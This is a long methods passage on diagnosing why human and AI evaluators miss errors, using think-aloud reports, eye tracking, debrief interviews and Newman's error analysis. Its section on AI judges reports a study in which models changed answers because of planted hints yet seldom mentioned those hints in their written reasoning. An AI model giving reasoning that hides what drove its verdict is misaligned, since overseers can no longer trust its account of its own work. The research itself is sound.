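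### Voicing thoughts and explaining them

The case for the method rests largely on *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980). They argue that people can report what they are currently attending to, which they hold in short-term memory. Saying thoughts aloud should change nothing if they are already in words. Putting images into words takes time but should not change the steps of the thinking. By contrast, a person who has to explain her thinking must produce information that she would not otherwise have attended to.

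The experiments that Ericsson and Simon review mostly fit this account. In one by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud while learning to tell patterns apart and 20 worked silently. The talkers took about 50% longer but solved as many problems. In another, by Gagné and Smith, people moved disks between pegs in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and those who had to give a reason for every move found shorter solutions. A payroll reviewer who has to justify each approval may also catch errors she would normally miss, so her transcript will contain little evidence about her usual misses.

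Telling reviewers to mention anything suspicious also goes beyond asking them to voice their thoughts. Ericsson and Simon give the example of drivers asked to report every traffic hazard, who have to keep checking whether what they see is a hazard. A reviewer given such an instruction has in effect received a warning.

Fox, Ericsson and Best tested the distinction in a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. On average, thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (r = −0.03), while describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it. Both tended to make people slower. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a review that summarises the meta-analysis, adds that the effect of thinking aloud may depend on the task.

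The experiment by Russo and colleagues gives reason to take that possibility seriously. They had 24 students do four kinds of task, some silently and some while thinking aloud. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students chose the better of two gambles, and lowered it by 14 points when they added three three-digit numbers in their heads. It made no significant difference on anagrams or visual puzzles. Ericsson and Simon had expected thinking aloud to cause trouble on tasks that strain short-term memory, which could explain the addition result. But the gambles met their conditions for thinking aloud to leave performance unchanged. Each comparison involved only six students who talked and six who did not, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

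An average effect near zero can hide gains on some tasks and losses on others, and a payroll reviewer may do several kinds of task in one file. Russo and colleagues recommend checking each new use of the method against a silent group. Such a check takes far more people than most think-aloud studies have. If 60% of silent reviewers catch an error, an experimenter needs nearly 200 reviewers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 14 percentage points.

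### What three reviewers might say

These are invented remarks by three reviewers who approved the payroll code:

| What the reviewer said | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| "Overtime, okay, that's the usual function. Now the tax bands. Is that threshold this year's?" | Inattention |
| "It adds up the week, and anything over 40 is overtime. Forty, yes, that's the standard. Fine." | Missing knowledge |
| "The contract says over 8 a day. This takes 40 off the week. Five eights are 40, so that's the same." | Limited reasoning |

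The third transcript is the strongest evidence. The reviewer states the rule, compares it with the code and says the mistaken step in her reasoning aloud, so she knew the rule and was attending to the right line. If she had gone on to say "or maybe not, but payroll must have agreed it", the experimenter would instead suspect that she had a high threshold for reporting errors.

The second reviewer clearly read the line, but only a knowledge test can show whether she didn't know the daily rule or knew it and didn't think of it. The first reviewer needs one too, because nothing she said shows that she knew the contract.

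The experimenter can test the coding by giving reviewers different kinds of help. Suppose coders attribute 60 reviewers' misses to missing knowledge. She gives 30 of those reviewers, chosen at random, the overtime clause, and asks the other 30 to look at the overtime function again. If 20 in the first group now find the error and only 4 in the second, most of the 60 probably did need to be told or reminded of the rule. If the groups do equally well, the coders probably mistook remarks that had another explanation for signs of missing knowledge.

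Thinking aloud has helped researchers who study reasoning separate hasty errors from considered ones. In *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023), 201 people across two studies thought aloud while solving verbal puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The recordings mostly supported psychologists' usual assumption that people who give the tempting answer have not reflected on it, but some people did reflect and still got the puzzle wrong. Thinking aloud did not disrupt performance compared with a control group.

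### Silence about the faulty line

A reviewer who says nothing about the overtime function may have skipped it, or she may have recognised it as familiar and approved it without putting the judgement into words. Ericsson and Simon explain that practised steps leave nothing in short-term memory to report. An adult adding 3 and 4 retrieves the answer directly, but when she multiplies 17 by 45 she produces intermediate results, such as 315, that she can say aloud. With experience, checking a familiar function becomes more like adding 3 and 4, so experts tend to say least about the parts of the work they know best.

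Asking experts to explain their judgements can change how they work. Ericsson and Simon describe a study by Baranowski in which an experimenter questioned clinical psychologists whenever one of their judgements "could use more explanation". The psychologists took two or three times as long as they had in silence, and seemed to weigh the evidence differently.

People also fall silent when a task becomes difficult, because they have no capacity left for talking. A reviewer may stop speaking just as she starts working through an uneven week. *Temporal Assessment of Self-Regulated Learning by Mining Students' Think-Aloud Protocols* notes that a long silence can mean either heavy mental load or highly automatic work. A record of the reviewer's gaze could at least show whether she looked at the line.

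Inattention is especially hard to detect in think-aloud transcripts, since a reviewer can't mention something she never noticed. Surry, Torre and colleagues (2018), in *A mixed-methods exploration of cognitive dispositions to respond and clinical reasoning errors*, recorded 14 medical students, residents and senior physicians talking about 15 multiple-choice questions each. Coders found that participants had overlooked, misread or invented information in 17 of their 146 right answers (12%) but only 4 of their 64 wrong ones (6%). The difference could be chance, but inattention can easily look harmless in a transcript. One participant realised while talking that the patient was already on a relevant drug, and wanted to change the answer. Someone who never realised this would have made no remark for the coders to find.

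### Flaws behind right answers

Surry and colleagues gave participants two minutes per question and had them describe their thinking after each block of five, so that talking would not disturb their answers. However, participants may have made up their explanations afterwards. The coders found incomplete knowledge in 54 of the 64 wrong answers (84%), but also in 61 of the 146 right answers (42%). If the researchers had studied only the wrong answers, they might have concluded that incomplete knowledge caused nearly all of them.

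Participants with a recorded gap in their knowledge were wrong 47% of the time (54 of 115), compared with 11% for those without one (10 of 95). If the gaps caused this whole difference and never helped anyone, filling them would have prevented about 42 of the 64 errors, or two thirds. That figure may be too high, because hard questions both expose gaps and produce errors. On the other hand, participants may not have mentioned some gaps. Others may have mentioned gaps that were irrelevant to the answer, or ruled out the wrong options using other knowledge.

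Two of the three coders did not know who was speaking or how that person had scored. This matters because of hindsight bias. Surry and colleagues recount an earlier study in which judges found more biases in a case when its outcome suggested an error. But all three coders were physicians and could often have recognised a wrong answer. They also settled the codes in discussion, so their complete agreement doesn't show how often independent coders would have agreed. To hide the outcome better, an experimenter could cut each transcript before the verdict and mix in transcripts from people who caught the error or reviewed a correct version of the code.

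Having evaluators write their explanations after the task avoids the strain of talking during it. In *Diagnostic errors by medical students* (Braun, Zwaan and colleagues, 2017), 88 students each diagnosed eight computer-based patients with shortness of breath. The students chose which of 12 screens of findings to open, and the software recorded which ones they opened and for how long. After each case, they explained in writing why they had chosen their diagnosis. They got 304 of the 704 diagnoses wrong.

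The three most common causes of these errors, according to Braun and colleagues, were poor diagnostic skills, such as misreading an X-ray (24%), inadequate knowledge (16%), and failing to appreciate relevant aspects of the case (15%). They attributed only 10% to premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis without considering others. Knowledge and skills together account for about 40% of the errors, compared with only about 3% for knowledge deficits in the investigation of 100 physicians' errors described earlier. Students know less than physicians, but Braun and colleagues suggest that the records in the older investigation may also have been too thin to reveal gaps in knowledge.

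In about a third of the wrong diagnoses, the screen records showed that the student had not seen an important finding. This can look like inattention even when it has another cause. A student might skip the heart ultrasound because she doesn't know that it can reveal an inflamed heart muscle, doesn't see that it matters for this patient, or never thinks of the disease. Braun and colleagues used the students' written explanations to choose between these causes. Some explanations make the cause clear, as when a student recognised a staining result but couldn't remember which bacterium it indicated. Others are harder to classify. A student who names a blood clot in the lung and mentions nothing else may have stopped too early, or may not have known enough to think of an alternative.

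The main coder classified every explanation, and a second coder checked 11% of them, with a kappa of 0.86. This suggests that they applied the categories consistently, but both knew that the diagnoses they were explaining were wrong. The causes also varied greatly from case to case. Inadequate knowledge was the most common cause of errors for tuberculosis, and faulty skills for a collapsed lung, so the overall percentages would change with a different set of patients.

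In a companion study, *Guessing right*, Braun, Borrmann and colleagues (2019) applied a similar method to 1,135 correct diagnoses by 148 students. The explanations were sound in 92% of cases and contained an error in 7%. In the remaining 1%, students said they had guessed. Half of the faulty explanations came from a lack of knowledge about how the disease works. The coders counted an explanation as sound if it contained no false statement, and as a guess only if the student admitted it, so some lucky students with brief explanations probably passed as competent. Flawed reasoning still seems much less common behind correct diagnoses than in Surry and colleagues' recordings, although the two teams counted different things as flaws.

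### How people check diagrams and proofs

Thinking aloud can show how an evaluator checks for errors, as well as what the evaluator doesn't know. Hungerford, Hevner and Collins (2004), in *Reviewing software diagrams*, recorded 12 experienced developers searching for defects in a software design. The design had one kind of diagram showing how stored data were related and another showing how data moved through the system. The most effective search patterns involved switching rapidly between the two. This suggests that reviewers miss some mismatches between diagrams because they check each diagram by itself. But the developers chose their own patterns, and those who understood the design better may have switched more. Assigning developers to a pattern at random would show whether switching itself helps.

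In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) had eight mathematicians think aloud while judging the four short arguments that had confused the students in Selden and Selden's study, along with some more advanced ones. The mathematicians used informal reasoning and particular examples as well as formal logic. Comparing their transcripts with the students' could suggest which checks the students left out, but the mathematicians also knew far more mathematics.

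Weber also describes a 2005 study in which he and Lara Alcock asked 13 mathematics students to judge a flawed proof. The proof showed that the square roots of 1, 2, 3 and so on keep increasing, and concluded that they grow without limit. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since a sequence can increase forever without passing a fixed limit. Six students rejected the proof, but only two of them for valid reasons. Recording only the verdicts would have credited the other four with catching an error they had not understood.

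When the interviewer asked whether the last line followed from the earlier ones, the number who rejected the proof rose to ten, so at least four students changed their minds. Most students had not been checking whether each step justified the next, which counts as inattention. But the question pointed to the faulty line and named the kind of fault, and a student could answer "no" just because the interviewer had asked. In a think-aloud study, the experimenter should save such questions until the reviewer has given her verdict, and then treat any change in it as the effect of a hint.

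### The written reasoning of AI judges

Many AI judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so experimenters can get a transcript with almost no extra work. But the writing is part of how the model reaches its answer, so asking for it differs from asking a person to voice thoughts she already has. In the experiment by Laddha and colleagues, some judges did better when they could reason at length. Reasoning written at an experimenter's request may therefore not explain why a judge that normally answers at once missed an error.

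The evaluator's written reasoning can also leave out what determined the verdict. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain answer. In cases where the hint led the model to change its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may mention hints more or less often, but an experimenter can't assume a fact played no part just because the reasoning omits it. Some commercial models also display only a summary of their reasoning, which can omit the step that went wrong.

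A judge's written reasoning can still suggest a cause to test, as when Claude gave the swapped fuel reserves as the official rule in Zietsman's experiment. The experimenter can test it by changing the reasoning. Suppose a judge approves the payroll code after writing that five 8-hour days make 40 hours, so the daily and weekly rules agree. She replaces this sentence with the hours for an uneven week, without saying what overtime is due, and lets the judge continue. As a control, she instead inserts a week of five 9-hour days, where the rules also agree. If the judge usually catches the error after the uneven week but not after the even one, it knew enough to find the error but hadn't thought of the right example.

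## Tracking where the evaluator looks

If a reviewer who is thinking aloud says nothing about the overtime function, an eye tracker can show whether she looked at it. The tracker shines infrared light at her eyes and uses the reflections to work out where on the screen she is looking. It records fixations, in which the eye rests on one spot for about a tenth of a second or more, and the rapid jumps between them. Dwell time is the total time spent looking at a chosen area. People can't reliably report where they looked. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would look.

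A gaze record shows that inattention caused a miss only if the reviewer could not have examined the line without looking at it, the tracker would have recorded a look, and she would have caught the error if she had looked. The record can't show that the last condition holds, because she may not have known the contract either. To test it, the experimenter has to direct her to the line, as one of the graded hints does.

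### Three classes of missed nodule

In 1978, Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody recorded the eye movements of radiologists searching chest X-rays for nodules, small round spots that can be an early sign of lung cancer. They divided the missed nodules into three classes by how long the radiologist had looked at them. The thresholds and shares below come from *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019). The last column uses the causes defined earlier.

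| Class | Gaze | Share of misses | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search error | Never within 2.8° of the nodule | About 30% | Inattention, or not knowing where to look |
| Recognition error | Within 2.8° for less than 600 ms | About 25% | Inattention or missing knowledge |
| Decision error | Within 2.8° for more than 600 ms | About 45% | Missing knowledge, limited reasoning or a high reporting threshold |

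These shares are rough, since *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer* (Van De Luecht and Reed, 2021) lists only two readers for the study.

An evaluator can look briefly at an error and still miss it through inattention, as in the Moses illusion, where people read the wrong name without noticing the mistake. Wu and Wolfe recount an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for nodules, and the last scan contained a picture of a gorilla. Twenty of them missed it, although their eyes rested on it for an average of 329 ms. Radiologists know what a gorilla looks like and can recognise one without reasoning, so these misses suggest inattention. A viewer who looks briefly at a nodule and misses it, however, might also not know what an early nodule looks like.

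Long looks are harder to interpret. A payroll reviewer may study the overtime line for ten seconds because she doesn't know the contract and is only checking the addition, because she is persuading herself that the two rules agree, or because she has seen the problem and is deciding not to report it. All three would count as decision errors.

Search errors are the best evidence of inattention, but making people look doesn't always help them. *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning* (Carmody, Nodine and Kundel, 1981) describes an earlier experiment in which radiologists viewed X-rays one section at a time, to ensure that they covered the whole film. The radiologists found no more nodules than when they saw the film whole, and raised 37% more false alarms. Dividing the film also stopped them from comparing a suspicious spot with the rest of the chest, so the result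 doesn't prove that search errors have a cause other than inattention. But an experimenter can't assume that every evaluator who didn't look at an error would have caught it by looking.

### Missed cancers that radiologists had looked at

In *Detection or decision errors?* (Manning, Ethell and Donovan, 2004), seven experienced radiologists searched 120 chest images containing 81 nodules and missed 27% of the nodules. The study tracked the eyes of four of the radiologists on 45 of the images, which contained 33 nodules. These four looked at every nodule they missed, for an average of 3.1 seconds, about half as long as they looked at the nodules they found. In 65% of misses, the look lasted more than a second, which Manning and colleagues treat as long enough for recognition. They conclude that most of the misses were failures of interpretation.

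Search errors made up 30% of misses in the 1978 study and none in the 2004 study, but the results for the remaining misses were very similar. Of the missed nodules that Kundel's radiologists had looked at, 64% were decision errors (45 out of 70). The similarity may be a coincidence, because Kundel used a threshold of 600 ms and Manning and colleagues used one second.

Manning and colleagues suggest that radiologists' mental templates for nodules and for normal structures may be too similar to tell apart reliably. That would be a kind of missing knowledge that an experimenter could not correct by supplying a fact. It also differs from limited reasoning, since more time would not necessarily help.

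The path of the eyes can reveal more than the dwell time. Carmody and colleagues looked for comparative scans, in which a radiologist looks at a nodule, jumps at least 5° away and then returns to it. Four radiologists made such scans for 19% of the nodules they reported with high confidence and 83% of those they reported with low confidence. They also did so for 86% of the nodules they looked at but did not report, which suggests that they had suspected most of these nodules and decided against them. The 1.7% rate given for normal X-rays is not directly comparable, because it is a share of eye movements rather than of places looked at. But the researchers counted only 59 such returns in 94 viewings of normal X-rays, so returning to any particular spot was unusual.

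In the payroll study, the experimenter could display the contract beside the code. If a reviewer looks back and forth between the daily limit and the weekly sum and then approves the code, limited reasoning is a likely cause. If she studies the sum but never looks at the overtime clause, she may not know the rule or may not have thought of it.

Evidence from written cases also suggests that people can read the decisive information and still reach the wrong answer. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024) gave 19 medical residents 12 cases, each with a diagnosis supposedly suggested by a colleague. The residents' diagnoses were correct 57% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Residents who accepted a wrong suggestion, or replaced it with another wrong diagnosis,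 had looked at the findings pointing to the correct one for an average of 3.9 seconds, almost as long as the 4.0 seconds for residents who agreed with a correct suggestion.

Residents who overturned a wrong suggestion looked at those findings for longer, 6.3 seconds on average. The extra time may have helped them, or they may have looked longer because they had already noticed that something didn't fit. Only 22 diagnoses fell into this group.

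### Search errors on CT scans

A CT scan is a stack of images through the body, so it contains far more to look at than an X-ray. *Characterizing Search, Recognition, and Decision in the Detection of Lung Nodules* (Rubin, 2015) tracked 13 radiologists reading 40 lung scans that contained 157 synthetic nodules, each 5 mm across. A nodule counted as searched if it lay within about 3 cm of a point where the radiologist had looked. By this measure, the radiologists searched an average of 26.7% of the lung, and the share of nodules searched ranged from 55% to 91%. Of 992 correct detections, 990 were of searched nodules.

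The radiologist who did worst within the searched region reported 47 of the 100 nodules there, missing 53 inside it and about 57 outside. The one who did best reported 103 of 124, missing 21 inside and about 33 outside. Search errors, the misses outside the region, therefore made up roughly half of the first radiologist's misses and 60% of the second's. Their share also varies with the task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that search errors almost disappeared when radiologists watched a simulated flight through the colon, and that most misses were recognition errors.

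In Rubin's study, radiologists searched 27% of the lung, and that search took in at least 55% of the synthetic nodules. If their gaze had been unrelated to the nodules, it would have taken in only about 27% of them. Wu and Wolfe cite the results as an example of experts learning which parts of an image they can ignore, but the nodules were placed at random in the lung, so knowing where nodules usually occur should not have helped. The nodules probably drew the radiologists' eyes from some distance away. A person can therefore notice something before looking at it, so the fact that she never looked at it is weaker evidence that she never registered it.

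### Nodules that radiologists may have registered without awareness

In Kundel's scheme, a brief look at a missed nodule counts as a failure to recognise it. DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists*, tested whether radiologists still respond to nodules they miss. Six radiologists and six people with no medical training searched 18 chest scans, nine of which contained 16 nodules between them. The radiologists missed 59% of the nodules, but they looked at the missed ones for an average of 228 ms, compared with 175 ms for the same places in normal scans (p = 0.005). Their pupils were also larger, a sign of arousal, with an average area of 1,446 pixels in the camera image compared with 1,349 (p = 0.04). The untrained group showed no significant difference on either measure.

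DiGirolamo and colleagues conclude that training enables radiologists to detect nodules without being aware of it. The average look of 228 ms is far below the 600 ms cutoff in Kundel's scheme, so a typical miss of this kind would count as a recognition error. But if DiGirolamo and colleagues are right, the radiologist's visual system had in some sense recognised the nodule, and the failure came later. The miss would then resemble a failure to use knowledge she already had, and prompting her to look at the spot again might help more than teaching her what nodules look like.

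The averages do not show that radiologists registered every nodule they missed. The average would also be 228 ms if nine out of ten missed nodules had received the same 175 ms as normal tissue and the tenth had received 705 ms. Failing to report a nodule also does not prove that the radiologist was unaware of it, since she may have slightly suspected it and dismissed the suspicion. The size of the effect is also uncertain because there were only six radiologists.

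Two looks of equal length can also differ in how much the viewer takes in. In *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels*, Alexander, Waite and colleagues (2026) recorded microsaccades, the tiny movements an eye makes while it rests on one spot. When the 26 participants found the nodule in an X-ray, they had made more microsaccades per fixation on the nodule than elsewhere, even when comparing fixations of equal length. When they missed it, there was no such difference. However, participants reported a nodule by pressing a button while looking at it, so finding the nodule may have caused the extra microsaccades, rather than the reverse.

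### Programmers who looked at the faulty line

In *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs*, Smith, Wallace and colleagues (2025) tracked 21 programmers looking for real bugs in three large programs. Each participant had a report describing the bug's symptoms and up to 30 minutes to find the cause by reading the code. They gave a fully correct location in about 18% of attempts. Even when their answers were poor, they had often looked at the faulty line at least briefly.

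This makes it unlikely that they failed only because they never reached the line, but they may not have examined it. In the less accurate attempts, participants looked at an average of 182 different lines, so a short fixation on the faulty one may have been just a glance. They already knew from the bug report that something was wrong, so they didn't fail for lack of a warning. Some may have lacked knowledge, since nine of the 21 asked an AI assistant about calloc, a standard function for reserving memory.

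Participants who located the bug more accurately reread more. In their attempts, 58.6% of fixations were on pieces of code they looked at more than once, compared with 50.7% in the others (p = 0.003). Average fixation length hardly differed. Smith and colleagues observed that successful participants often returned to the faulty line or spent longer on it. But participants had to enter the line number as their answer, so anyone who had found the bug had a reason to look back at it.

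Evaluators can look at something for longer without checking it more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 software practitioners review four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which ones between participants. Participants looked longer at the same code when it had the label, by about 15 seconds (60%) for one 25-line passage. The length of their eye jumps did not change, which the researchers interpret as equally thorough scanning. However, many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly.

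The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used it in their review. Some of the extra time may therefore have come from comparing the code with a statement of its purpose rather than from distrust of AI. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not score whether participants found them, so the experiment doesn't show whether looking longer prevented any misses.

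### Choosing the thresholds and the area

The threshold for a long look is partly arbitrary. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts it at about half a second, while other researchers have used 600 ms or a full second. Suppose that in 20 of 100 misses, the evaluator looked at the error for between half a second and a second. Raising the threshold from half a second to a second would turn those 20 from decision errors into recognition errors. A single threshold is also unlikely to suit every error, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, as *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out.

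Thresholds for nodules are even less suitable for code. The programmers in Smith and colleagues' study averaged about 435 ms per fixation, so two fixations on a line would exceed 600 ms. A better approach is to record how long people who know the contract look at the overtime line before they catch the error, and to check whether the conclusions hold at several thresholds.

The experimenter also has to decide how close to an error the evaluator's gaze must land to count as looking at it. People see some detail around the point of fixation, but how much depends on the task. Wu and Wolfe cite an experiment in which detection of nodules in a briefly shown X-ray fell by half when the nodules were 5° from where the viewer was looking. For CT scans, *Distraction in diagnostic radiology* replaced the usual 5° circle with one half as wide. With a smaller circle, more misses count as search errors.

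At a distance of 60 cm, Kundel's 2.8° is about 3 cm on the screen. If lines of code are 6 mm apart, a reviewer looking at the overtime line would also seem to have looked at nearly five lines above and below it. Tracker errors add to the problem. Staal and colleagues double-spaced their text but accepted calibration errors of up to 4°, or about 4 cm at that distance, so they may have attributed some looks to the wrong finding.

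### Errors with no single location

When an error is an omission, the evaluator has nothing to look at. One of Smith and colleagues' bugs was a memory leak, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. The program released the record for an input device without first releasing a second record attached to it. The fix was to add the missing instruction, but the researchers had to mark an existing line as the bug's location, so they chose the one that released the device's record. A programmer could look at that line for several seconds, confirm that it did its job, and never think about the second record, but her gaze would still suggest that she had examined the error.

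The same bug also involved two files, one that reserved the memory and one that should have released it. One participant identified the memory that leaked but not where the program should have released it. A programmer may look at both places ten minutes apart without connecting them, and her total dwell times would not show this. The experimenter should define all the places a person needs to compare and record whether she looked at them in close succession. This record would still not be enough for the weekly overtime sum, because the week of long and short days that exposes the error is in neither the code nor the contract.

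## Asking the evaluator afterwards

An eye tracker can show that a reviewer looked at the overtime line for ten seconds, but not how she interpreted it. In a debrief, the experimenter asks her after the task why she missed the error. Her answer identifies the cause only if she was aware of it at the time, still remembers it, is willing to admit it, and did not get the idea from the question.

### Ways of asking

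In the simplest debrief, the experimenter shows the reviewer the error and asks an open question, such as "Why do you think you missed this?" The reviewer can name a cause the experimenter hadn't thought of. But, as in the experiment on the unchecked quantity, she may call herself careless because the error looks obvious once she has seen it.

A fixed list of causes makes the answers easier to count, but the reviewer has to distinguish between the causes. In *Plausibility as Failure*, people rating AI answers often confused criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. A reviewer may likewise tick "lack of attention" when she read a line closely but misunderstood it. The list may also suggest a cause she would not have mentioned otherwise, so the open question should come first.

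The experimenter can instead replay a recording of the screen, without revealing the error, and ask the reviewer what she was thinking at each point. The recording helps her remember, but she may also infer her thoughts from it, as a stranger would. If she sees the overtime function scroll past in two seconds, she may say that she skipped it, even if she had recognised it and judged it sound. Asking her what she remembers before playing each part helps to separate memory from inference.

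In another kind of interview, the reviewer does the task again while the interviewer watches where she fails, so the result depends less on her self-assessment. An experimenter who combines these methods should leave the open question and the list until last, because revealing the error spoils the replay and the repeated task.

### Newman's interviews with schoolchildren

In the 1970s the Australian language educator Anne Newman developed an interview of this last kind to find out why children get mathematics questions wrong. Ellerton and Clements (1992), in *Implications of Newman Research for the Issue of "What Is Basic in School Mathematics?"*, describe the procedure. The child tries the question again, and the interviewer then makes five requests:

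1. Read the question aloud (reading).
2. Say what it asks you to do (comprehension).
3. Say how you could find the answer (transformation).
4. Work it out, explaining each step (process skills).
5. Write down the answer (encoding).

The interviewer classifies the error by the first step at which the child fails.

*Analyzing Children's Errors on Written Mathematical Tasks* (Clements, 1980) reports the results of Newman's 1976 study. Newman gave 917 sixth-graders in Melbourne a 40-question test, and interviewers saw 124 of the weakest within two weeks, for about two hours each. Teachers agreed not to answer questions about the test in the meantime. The children repeated more than 70% of their 3,002 errors. The interviewers attributed 47% of the errors to reading, comprehension or transformation, 26% to process skills, 2% to encoding, and 25% to carelessness or lack of motivation.

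An interview can overturn a plausible guess based on written work. John, a 14-year-old, had ordered three fractions from smallest to largest as 2/5, 1/4, 1/3. Clements suspected that John thought a larger denominator always made a fraction smaller. At the interview, John gave a different wrong order, read 2/5 as "two-five" and said he had guessed. The interview's five requests located his difficulty but did not show how far it went. Further questions the next day showed that he could shade one eighth of a rectangle but not three eighths.

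An interviewer could adapt the requests for the payroll reviewer by asking her to read the overtime function, say what it should do and how she would check it, then carry out the check and give a verdict. If she says that overtime starts at 40 hours a week, she doesn't know the contract or hasn't thought of it. If she states the daily rule but proposes to test only five 8-hour days, limited reasoning is the more likely cause. However, the requests also direct her to the right function and make her explain herself, so she may do better than in the original review.

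Newman's rule also records only the first failure. If a reviewer lacks the contract and also would not have thought of an uneven week, the rule records only the missing knowledge. White's *A Revaluation of Newman's Error Analysis* describes a version by Casey in which the interviewer helps the child past each failure and then continues. Casey used it with 120 seventh-graders on problems with many steps. According to Clements, 38% of the children's wrong answers involved three or more errors. Casey's version can therefore reveal joint causes, but like any series of hints, it also gives the person more time to think.

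### When an error does not recur

In Newman's scheme, a child who gets the question right on the second attempt has usually made a careless error or not tried the first time. The interviewer still makes the five requests to check this. Clements concedes that calling an error careless is another way of saying that nobody knows why the child made it.

The rule goes wrong when performance varies by chance. Three fractions can be put in six orders, so if John had guessed at random again, he would have had a one in six chance of being right, and a correct guess would have made his original error look careless. Conversely, a child who knows a method but slips on 30% of attempts will slip twice in a row on about 9% of questions, and the interviewer will look for a gap in knowledge that isn't there.

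The same problem arises with reviewers. With k (knowing the rule), s (missing the error despite knowing it) and g (catching it without knowing it) as in the earlier model of slips and guesses, and two independent attempts,

share of misses labelled careless = [ks(1 − s) + (1 − k)(1 − g)g] / [ks + (1 − k)(1 − g)]

Suppose 70 of 100 reviewers know the rule and miss the error 20% of the time, while the other 30 guess whether to accept or reject the file. The first group produces 14 misses and the second 15. On a second attempt, about 11 of the 14 and 7 or 8 of the 15 will be right. If every miss corrected on the second attempt is classed as careless, 64% of the misses get that label, although only 48% came from people who knew the rule. Requiring reviewers to name the error reduces lucky guesses. But the two attempts may still not be independent, since someone who habitually skims will probably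 skim again.

People who lack a correct method don't always repeat the same wrong one. *Toward a Stable Diagnostic Representation of Students' Errors in Algebra* compared two ways of diagnosing students' errors, one of which looked for "bugs", or systematic faulty procedures. Many of the bugs it identified were unstable, and the stable ones tended to be infrequent.

The share of errors labelled careless also depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In *Newman Error Analysis*, Ellerton and Clements (1996) gave 24 questions to 145 seventh-graders in Malaysia. On a simple subtraction question about absent pupils, 12% of them made errors, and interviewers classed 71% of those errors as careless. Another question asked how many boys were in a group of 20 children with four more girls than boys. On that one, 90% of the pupils made errors, and only 1% of the errors were classed as careless.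 When nearly everyone can do a question, most errors will disappear on a second attempt, whatever caused them.

Shares can mislead in comparisons between people too. In Clements's study of seventh-graders, low achievers made more errors from carelessness or lack of motivation than average achievers did, about 3.3 per pupil compared with 2.2. These errors were a smaller share of the low achievers' total, 21% compared with 38%, only because low achievers made so many errors of other kinds.

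One remedy is to retest people who were right the first time. If many of them fail, performance is unstable, and a recovery by someone who failed earlier is weaker evidence of carelessness. White describes a later version of the interview in which Ellerton and Clements also questioned children about correct answers, and classified a correct answer as faulty if the child didn't understand it. With reviewers, the experimenter can plant further errors that depend on the same rule, as in the slip method described earlier.

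### What people can know about their own errors

Even an honest evaluator may not know why she missed an error. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by applying a plausible theory rather than by observing the process that produced it. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

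Nisbett and Wilson also pointed out that observers who only hear about a situation tend to give the same explanations as the people who were in it. An experimenter can use this as a control by describing the payroll review to people who never took part and asking them why a reviewer would miss the overtime error. If 60% of them say "she was in a hurry" and 60% of the actual reviewers say they were in a hurry, the reviewers may be drawing on a common belief about mistakes. The belief could still be true, but the debrief has added no evidence for it.

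Ericsson and Simon replied that the failures Nisbett and Wilson collected do not discredit all verbal reports. Ericsson and Simon's account of memory also covers reports made soon after a short task. But many of the experiments Nisbett and Wilson cited asked people for the cause of their behaviour, which they may never have had in mind. A shopper who sees the stockings in one order can't observe what she would have chosen if the order had been different.

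On this account, "What did you think when you read the overtime line?" is a better question than "Why did you miss the error?" To answer the second, the evaluator would have to say what would have led her to catch the error, and she has no memory of that. The first question has limits too, because after an hour of code she may fill gaps in her memory with whatever would make sense.

Choice blindness experiments show how easily people can explain choices they didn't make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials the researchers secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about 13% of the switches at the time. When they missed a switch, they generally gave reasons, sometimes mentioning features that only the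 rejected face had. An experimenter could similarly test a replay debrief by slipping in a clip from another reviewer's session. If people explain those clips as fluently as their own, their explanations are poor evidence of memory.

Reviewers may also know the cause and conceal it. A professional may prefer to blame a temporary lapse in concentration than admit to lacking knowledge the job requires. This could help explain why programmers who missed the unchecked quantity, even after a warning, blamed inattention more often than lack of knowledge. Other people may have a reason to claim ignorance instead. A trainee may find it easier to say that nobody taught her the rule, and a doctor facing a complaint may prefer to call a disease obscure than admit to not reading a test result. Anonymity weakens these motives, and the experimenter can check the answers with a knowledge test disguised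 among other questions.

### Judging someone else's error from the record

Outsiders have less reason to protect the evaluator, but they have to reconstruct her thinking from what she left behind. In *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (2005), Mark Graber, Nancy Franklin and Ruthanna Gordon did this for 100 diagnostic errors. They found the cases through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports, then studied the records and, where possible, interviewed the clinicians. The figure of about 3% for knowledge deficits comes from this study.

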